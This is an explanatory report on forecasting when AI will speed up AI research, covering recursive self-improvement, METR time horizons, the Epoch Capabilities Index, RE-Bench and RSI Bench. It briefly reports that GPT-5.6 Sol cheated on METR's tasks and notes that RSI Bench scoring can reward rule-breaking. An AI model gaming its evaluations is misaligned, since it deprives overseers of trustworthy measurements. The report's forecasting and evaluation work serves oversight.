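# Forecasting when AI will accelerate AI research, and the benchmarks meant to give early warning

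## What it means for AI to speed up AI research, and what counts as an early warning

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and, less reliably, suggest what to try next. If this help lets companies build each new model sooner, and each new model helps more than the last, AI progress could speed up sharply in a short time. Forecasters want to know which measurements would change before that happened, and how far in advance. The most familiar candidates are benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score their models. Others include staff surveys, company records and economic models.

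"AI research" here means all the work of making AI systems more capable, including engineering. Many sources call it AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts data collection, new algorithms and training procedures, and even chip design for AI as AI R&D. It is the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

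### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. To make one, a company gathers and filters a huge amount of text and other data, trains a neural network on it for weeks or months across many thousands of chips, trains the network further on tasks with gradable answers, and tests the result. Much of the labour goes into preparing for the main training run. Because a full run is expensive, staff try their ideas on small models first and keep the few that seem likely to work at scale.

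*When AI builds itself*, from the research institute at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building AI into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. Suppose someone suspects that more mathematics in the training data would make a model better at programming. Deciding that the idea deserves a week of scarce chips is research. Assembling the data, launching a dozen small training runs and restarting the ones that crash is engineering. Deciding whether a small gain is noise, and guessing whether it would survive in a model a thousand times larger, is research again.

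Toner and colleagues draw a similar distinction, between research scientists and research engineers, but grant that the two jobs overlap. AI helped with engineering first. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. That was far more than one person could have made alone.

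Engineering is also much easier to measure, because code either passes its tests or fails them. A team may take months to discover that it chose a bad experiment, and it never sees the results of the experiments it passed over. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that a large gap remains in choosing goals. Researchers call the missing ability research taste, which means knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Evidence from engineering alone could therefore make a company look close to full automation even if its AI had barely improved at research taste, the hardest part to automate.

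### From Good's argument to recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

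Good's argument has two gaps for a forecaster. It starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it skips the long period in which AI does some research tasks very well and others badly. It also doesn't address speed. Each machine might improve on its predecessor by a smaller margin, or take more chips and more time to design, which would make progress slow. Whether this would happen is now the main dispute, though Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

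*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells Good's idea as a cycle in which machines that have made themselves smarter find further improvements, and so on. This cycle is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and asks what exactly the "self" is. The question is fair, because the process that builds AI is what improves. Claude writes code and runs experiments inside a company that also has staff, chips and money, and the result is a different model, not a rewrite of Claude's own network.

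*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a chain in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no such system exists yet. In this full form of RSI, no human researchers are left in the process. In the broader sense, RSI is under way whenever AI improves the process that builds AI, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next.

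### Automation and acceleration can come apart

Under partial automation, AI does some of the work, sometimes much of it, and people direct it. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments that people ask for. The research group Epoch AI has proposed a scale of automation from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic used the scale to report that in August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

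Full automation means that AI runs the whole research process, from choosing the question to training its successor. This differs from a self-feeding loop, in which better AI shortens the time needed to build the next improvement. If successive generations take twelve, eight and then five months to build, a loop is running, but if they take twelve, eight and eight, AI has sped up the company's development only once.

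A loop can start well before full automation. In the scenario Anthropic thinks most likely on current evidence, people still set directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound. Full automation also doesn't guarantee a loop. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over a growing share of the research but each round of work yields too little improvement to drive the next. Counting automated tasks therefore can't distinguish a fizzle from an explosion.

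### Share of tasks, labour uplift and pace of progress

Much of the confusion about AI's contribution comes from treating three quantities as one. The simplest is the share of tasks automated, such as the fraction of code that AI writes or of experiments that it runs. Even this is hard to measure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that people may spend hours learning enough about a problem to brief the AI on it, and that it is unclear how to count those hours.

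Having AI do a large share of the work also speeds up a project less than one might expect. If AI did half the hours of a project instantly, the project would finish twice as fast. If it did 90%, the project would finish at most ten times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the remaining tenth. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Real projects speed up less than this, since someone has to check what the AI produced. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude began to write more code.

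Labour uplift measures how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration" and defines it with a thought experiment in which a company can either keep using AI or give it up and have its whole staff work faster, in meetings and in thinking as well as in coding. The uplift is the speed-up at which the company would value the two options equally. An uplift of four means that AI is as valuable to the company as having staff who do four hours' work in every hour.

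Labour uplift is often confused with two other measures. One is the value of a bigger staff, but four times as many people are worth much less than the same people working four times as fast. The other is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to exceed labour uplift because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but presumably nobody would have spent that long on it without Claude.

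The pace of progress is how fast AI capability rises overall, compared with an earlier period. People worry about this pace, but it rises less than labour uplift does, because experiments need chips as well as researchers and some progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's best guess is that a fourfold labour uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

One way to measure progress is effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains its new model with twice the compute of the last one, and uses methods that need only half as much compute to reach the same training loss, a measure of the model's errors on its training data. Effective compute has grown fourfold, because the old methods would have needed four times the last model's compute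 to match the new model's loss. If the company has been making a fourfold gain every year and starts making one every six months, its pace on this measure has doubled.

An AI developer could double its pace by buying chips faster, without any help from AI. Anthropic's safety policy accounts for this in its two-part threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of AI research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets an outside assessment as implying that it already has.

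### Why lead time matters

An early warning signal is a measurement that changes noticeably before AI greatly accelerates AI research, and early enough for people to act. Its lead time is the time between the warning and that acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the concern in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*: some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Toner and colleagues see danger in this because people inside the companies would understand and control less of the research, and everyone would have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them.

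How much warning is enough depends on who has to act. With a few months' notice, a company could tighten its monitoring, restrict what a model may do internally or hold back a training run. Governments need far longer. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a pause, but thinks a meaningful one would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The arms-control regimes it takes as a precedent took decades to build.

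Acceleration also makes a warning less useful, because once the pace has doubled, a year's warning has to cover what used to be two years of progress. Delays in recognizing the signal reduce the lead time further. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment nearly four months after the July date. Toner and colleagues fear a worse case, in which enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

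A signal can be late for one event and early for another. If Cotra is right, it is too late to warn of a doubled pace at Anthropic, but warning of full automation, or of a pace many times faster, could still come in time.

### Five tests of a warning signal

An early warning should track what people fear, which is a large rise in the pace of progress. A coding score measures only one contributor to that. A warning can also be tied to the wrong milestone. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that waited for an AI able to replace its researchers might get no warning even if its pace of progress doubled.

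Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to give earlier warning than records of AI use inside companies, because a model must be able to do a job before anyone relies on it. They rank research skills from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, up to setting strategy. Full automation requires the highest skills, and evidence about those may arrive only shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to progress from one lower skill to the next, which gives some idea of when it will reach the highest.

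A benchmark can give early warning only while its scores have room to rise. It reaches saturation when models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. After that, scores can stay flat even if capability is rising quickly. This is already a problem. In the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

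An early-warning measure can give a false alarm, rising sharply with no acceleration to follow. AI may be automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and grade first, in which case, on the sceptical view that Toner and colleagues describe, rapid gains only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner. Code output is an obvious candidate for false alarms. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. False alarms make people less willing to act on the next warning. They also leave room for argument afterwards, because people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away results that don't fit their view. A threshold set in advance, like Anthropic's doubling, is harder to argue with, though the dispute over whether the company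 has crossed it shows that such thresholds still need interpretation.

*Can outsiders check it?* Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is held inside companies. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer. This information is patchy, and companies may select it to attract investment. Even when a company gives assessors access, readers may not see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic says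 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

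## Broad capability benchmarks and why they may warn late

Two measures dominate the debate over how fast AI is improving. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Forecasters use both to detect AI speeding up AI research because each puts several years of models on a single scale, though neither was designed for that purpose.

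### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR uses automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from a few seconds' work to more than a day's. It pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. An expert estimates the time for tasks that too few people complete or nobody attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%.

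Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. The version that METR (2026) set out in a March research note is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are the two numbers that METR adjusts to match the model's record. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly right for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve then gives the model a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, and its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

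A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People often misread the horizon as the time a model works alone, or as an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people whose times it uses to new hires or freelancers, who are competent but have never seen the project before.

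From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Growth since 2024 has been much faster. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from METR's January 2026 data, or about tenfold a year. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and said it could not measure further without new tasks. It has since added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

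### How the ECI merges benchmarks

The ECI deals with a different problem. Hardly any benchmark is informative about both an old model and a new one. Epoch AI uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. Suppose an old model scores 40% on an easy benchmark and a newer model scores 90% on it. Only the newer model has taken a harder benchmark, where it scores 30%. The easy benchmark places the two models relative to each other, and the newer model's 30% then places the harder benchmark relative to both. With enough overlaps of this kind, every model and benchmark gets a position on the same scale. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counted 37 benchmarks in the index in spring 2026.

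Epoch anchors the scale by arbitrarily giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. It is unclear what a point is worth in practice. As Nguyen and Fithian observe, Epoch can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to an outside unit such as human time, but this also makes the score harder to interpret.

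### Running out of hard tasks

Saturation is the most obvious reason to expect little warning, and the time horizon came close to it in 2026. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but this was still too few. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours, so the estimate for Mythos Preview depended on a handful of tasks.

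Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. If a working week means 40 hours, METR's November result is well below that guess and at the 80th percentile of her original forecast. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose. Still, an expert with inside knowledge of the benchmark raised her estimate fourfold in under two months, when the measurement had become very imprecise for long horizons.

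With few long tasks, the estimated horizon also becomes more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks on which the model did very well. Surprisingly, editing the model's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on these trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. A rise from 9 hours to 12 could therefore occur without any change in performance on long tasks.

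Models can also make a measurement unreliable by cheating. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

Benchmark builders can respond to saturation by writing harder tasks, and Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks the pessimism about it has gone too far. His example is GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from late 2023 that lasted about two years, through the arrival of reasoning models. He adds that even a benchmark that models max out on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression with a number. That is true, but the number shows only that capability has reached at least a certain level. Early warning requires knowing how quickly capability is growing beyond that level, which a maxed-out benchmark can't measure.

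Tasks can also take so long to build that models solve many of them before the benchmark is released. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski developed MirrorCode, in which an AI must rebuild a program from its documentation and from watching how the original behaves, without seeing the source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release and could also do one that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Anthropic reports that models saturated two older benchmarks, SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, in two years and CORE-Bench in fifteen months. If faster AI research shortens these lifetimes further, benchmarks will saturate fastest when people most want to consult them.

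### Clean tasks and messy work

Almost every task in these benchmarks has a clear goal and an automatic check, while research often has neither. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most economically valuable work. It has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their output as a whole than when a program runs tests on it.

For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, a real part of AI research, and METR's own researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)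 tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the length of tasks that models complete in real use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do.

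A benchmark that runs ahead of real work can still give early warning if the gap is steady. If the horizons on the benchmark and on real work both doubled every 3.6 months, a ratio of 33 would mean that real work trailed by about five doublings, or a year and a half. The benchmark would then show what models would be doing inside companies eighteen months later. But the ratio isn't steady. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If the benchmark's lead is unknown and growing, it will produce false alarms.

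### One missing skill

An index that covers many skills can hide the one that matters. Suppose an index averages ten skills. Nine improve from 60 to 90, while research taste stays at 20. The average rises from 56 to 83, but people still have to choose every experiment. If a later model raises research taste from 20 to 90 and improves at nothing else, the average rises by only 7 points, even though this change could start a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but one benchmark among 37 would have a similarly small influence on it.

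The example assumes that skills can improve separately, but they often improve together. Todd notes that Anthropic's version of the ECI correlates well with METR's time horizons. If research taste rose with other skills, a broad index would track it well enough. METR's judgment tasks give a reason to doubt that it does, since models that could handle a week of programming produced no usable evaluation. An index can also only include skills that somebody has tested. When Toner and colleagues wrote up their workshop, they knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy. They thought realistic benchmarks would need whole codebases and records of past experiments. Companies keep much of that material secret, and whatever is public may already be in the models' training data.

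### No agreed danger score

Even if the measurements were perfect, no one would know what level should trigger a warning. Toner and colleagues suggest that high degrees of automation will probably require AI that can reliably complete tasks that take people several months or more. *METR Time Horizons* contains a guess that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies do their research roughly twice as fast, and that models might reach it in early 2028. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were already advancing about twice as fast as before. The best public models at the time had horizons of about a week, about 26 times shorter than six months. Anthropic may have had stronger models in-house, and doubling the speed of research may not be quite the same as doubling the rate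 of capability progress. Even so, a discrepancy this large makes a time-horizon threshold a poor early warning.

Cotra suggests that the threshold might be lower than people expect because longer projects are easier to divide. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is nearly impossible to split among several people. A month-long project splits fairly easily, and one that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces that a team can work on in parallel. If this held without exception, an AI that could dependably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the work. It would go from two-week tasks to open-ended ones without a long intermediate stage that anyone could observe.

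Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project into parts that workers can do without understanding the whole might itself take two months. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that getting good at multi-week tasks doesn't make a junior developer able to lead a million-line software project. METR's tasks are probably still too short to show who is right.

### Scores that arrive late

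Public charts cover only the models that companies let outsiders test. Researchers at the companies often start using a new model before its release, and Toner and colleagues expect a company that gains a research advantage from its best model to keep that model private for longer. Testing adds to the delay because a METR evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases.

Some delay would remain even if companies opened everything to inspection, because a finished model's score reflects research already done. Suppose researchers start making progress twice as fast in January, and it takes four months to prepare a training run, carry it out and test the result. The first model to benefit would come out in May.

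Forecasters then have to notice the change. The table measures time from that first model and compares the old rate of 14 ECI points a year with a doubled rate of 28. It assumes that individual models typically land about 3 points above or below the trend, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Months since the first faster model | Rise at the old rate | Rise at the doubled rate | Gap | Gap as a multiple of the assumed scatter |
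|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 14 | 28 | 14 | 4.7 |

After three months the gap is barely larger than the scatter. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about one model in eight would land that far above an unchanged trend by luck, and forecasters pay most attention to the record-holder, whose score is often the one luck has raised most. The change is fairly clear after six months and unmistakable after twelve. Development adds four months, so a doubling in January becomes fairly clear in November. By then, models still under development would hold another nine points of progress.

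The true scatter may be smaller or larger than 3 points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares pairs of Anthropic models with the same date and finds differences of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the index. The models in each pair may be versions of a single base model, and models from different companies presumably vary more.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to interpret one high score. It seemed to represent six months of progress in two when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but outside estimates put it on trend for the whole industry. Todd suspected that the two indices used different mixtures of benchmarks, but the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own figures, so this can hardly be the explanation. His suggestion that Anthropic had been behind and caught up fits better. He also thought an unusually large training run might be responsible,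 in which case the company had brought future progress forward and couldn't do so again. METR later used Anthropic's version of the index to date the faster pace to October 2025, but its assessment wasn't published until November 2026.

Although a new model's score comes after the research that produced the model, it is an early sign of the research the model will go on to do. Staff need time to learn what a new model is good for, and dprkay expects a fairly long wait before it affects progress. A benchmark that measures the right skills could give warning during that wait.

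### The case for watching them anyway

Many forecasters know these objections and still rely on time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Todd would choose METR's measure if he could look at only one benchmark, because its tasks resemble the work that could start a feedback loop.

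The trend is also more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis accounting for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that doubles every model's horizon doesn't affect the doubling time, which is what would change if progress accelerated. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

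So a steeper line can at least reveal an acceleration already under way, as it did in early 2024, when both the ECI and the time horizon began to rise about twice as fast. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this mainly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success), and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of that yet. The acceleration in 2024 was real, but AI was contributing little to the research at the time, so it would have been a false alarm for anyone watching for recursive self-improvement.

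Using slopes to say that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as they do in degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond that range difficulty climbs steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A fast rise on the chart can be partly due to AI moving through a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

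### Evidence that both camps can absorb

Toner and colleagues concluded that existing evidence, including benchmark results, was insufficient for measuring, understanding or forecasting the automation of AI research. They wanted better data but doubted it would settle the debate over how fast AI will progress, since both sides can explain away results that don't fit their view. For example, if models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect a plateau see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools and predict a sudden jump once someone fixes them.

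People who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion could also both read METR's November results as support for their view. The first group can point out that models complete a week of programming but still can't design a useful evaluation, which is what they predicted. The second can reply that a year earlier models couldn't complete even a day of programming. Toner and colleagues also describe a possible "expanding pie", in which each round of automation reveals new kinds of work that only people can do. In that case, a model could pass every test that researchers know how to write today, and there would still be work for them to do.

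Their own list of what to measure includes long tasks, messy tasks with vague goals, and learning new facts and skills on the job. They rated all three as especially valuable, but only long tasks, which METR already tracked, also seemed easy to measure.

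## Research tasks with a fixed goal and a score

Developers can also test research ability directly by scoring models on AI research tasks. An agent, a model that can run code and use other tools by itself, receives working code and a number to improve, such as training time or accuracy. It tries as many changes as its budget allows, and a program grades the final version. Agents now do far better than skilled people on some of these tests but barely improve the starting code on others.

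### RE-Bench and Anthropic's speed test

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is an early example. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven automatically scored research-engineering problems, which METR designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. Short limits favour agents, because an agent can try dozens of changes while a person is still reading the code. With more time, the result depends more on who can keep finding improvements after the easy ones run out.

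METR later reused the seven problems in its time-horizon measurements, converting each score to a pass or a fail. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's logs, o1-preview passed about 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Scored this way, RE-Bench is saturated. Some forecasters had never put much weight on it because they thought an AI could beat it and still be far from automating research.

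The rise also differed by developer. After GPT-5, OpenAI's models passed 35%, 35% and 25% of the time, while Anthropic's climbed to 97%. Someone tracking only OpenAI's models would have seen a slight decline.

Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times, and describes Claude as superhuman at this part of research.

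The description seems fair for this task, but the 52-fold speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. If that code had been four times as fast, the same final program would count as a 13-fold speed-up. The human figure also measures only the time needed to reach a modest target, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month. A company's research would not become 52 times as fast either, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

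### RSI Bench

Scale AI, a company that helps others build AI systems, released RSI Bench on December 2, 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research, making it much broader than RE-Bench. The tasks include choosing training data, designing model architectures, making models cheaper to run, and building better evaluations.

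Each task starts with a baseline that already works. The agent gets the code, data, rules and a validation script, which it can run as often as it likes to check its progress. Its budget is at most 12 H100-hours. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, so this could mean one chip for twelve hours or four chips for three. When the agent stops or runs out of time, Scale copies its submission into a clean environment and grades it on a hidden test. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent has closed:

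score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems and the best possible result is 100%. An agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the 89 points, or 71% of the gap. An agent that makes the result worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100. An invalid submission scores 0, so an agent that breaks the rules can score higher than one that follows them but makes the result worse. Each model attempts every task three times, and Scale averages all the attempts, which limits the effect of a lucky one.

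GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. 凤凰网's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays WIRED's coverage, puts Grok 4.7 last at 4.7%. It also wrongly describes the scores as percentage improvements over the baseline's performance. In the example above, the agent solves almost seven times as many problems as the baseline but scores 71.

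Scores were lowest in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, where no model averaged above 6.2%. The low scores could reflect a real weakness. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) notes that on another benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, most agents didn't change the core learning algorithm. Pre-training experiments are also slow. If a trial run takes an hour, a 12-hour budget allows twelve tries on one chip, whereas an agent speeding up a short program might make hundreds.

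But the scoring could explain part of the result. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score, and acknowledge that the theoretical best isn't always achievable. A language model can't reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the next word is often unpredictable. If the baseline has a loss of 3.5 and the best achievable method with the available chips reaches 3.2, an agent that finds this method would score about 9%. A score of 6% would then be most of what was achievable, and it would be wrong to call it a near-total failure. Human scores on the same tasks would settle the matter, but the scale runs from a baseline to a theoretical limit and doesn't include a human level.

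Scale also selected the tasks partly for being hard. Before it accepts a task, four frontier agents attempt it, and two Scale researchers check that it is still hard for frontier models and that it separates weaker models from stronger ones. This leaves RSI Bench room to measure further gains, but it also means that scores are low partly because of how the tasks were chosen. The change in score from one model to the next is therefore more informative than the score itself. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

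Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They assume that agents would at least need to be proficient at these tasks to achieve it, which is plausible if it means improvement without human researchers. They don't say what score would count as proficient. 凤凰网 goes further, suggesting that the benchmark makes a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, look premature. Earlier that week, Amodei had called on the whole industry to limit recursive self-improvement. He wants those limits in place before it arrives, so the benchmark result doesn't contradict him.

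RSI Bench is also small in scale. OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, lists a sample pre-training task that needs 18,432 H100-hours per run, about 1,500 times RSI Bench's maximum. At that size, an agent has to find ideas that still work on larger models, which is closer to what companies need. But few organisations could afford to repeat such a test for every new model, and infrequent tests give late warnings. OpenRSI Index scores agents against the human recipe they start from, and Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* uses published, human and frontier-model results as references. Both kinds of comparison are easier to interpret than a distance to a theoretical limit.

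### What counts as full marks

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that also measured the share of a gap closed. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The bottom of the scale was the weak supervisor's own score, and the top was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a method that got the strong model to 70 using only the weak model's supervision would have closed half the gap.

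Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, but the compute cost about $22.50 an hour, so a company might not mind the extra time. Anthropic also cautions that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

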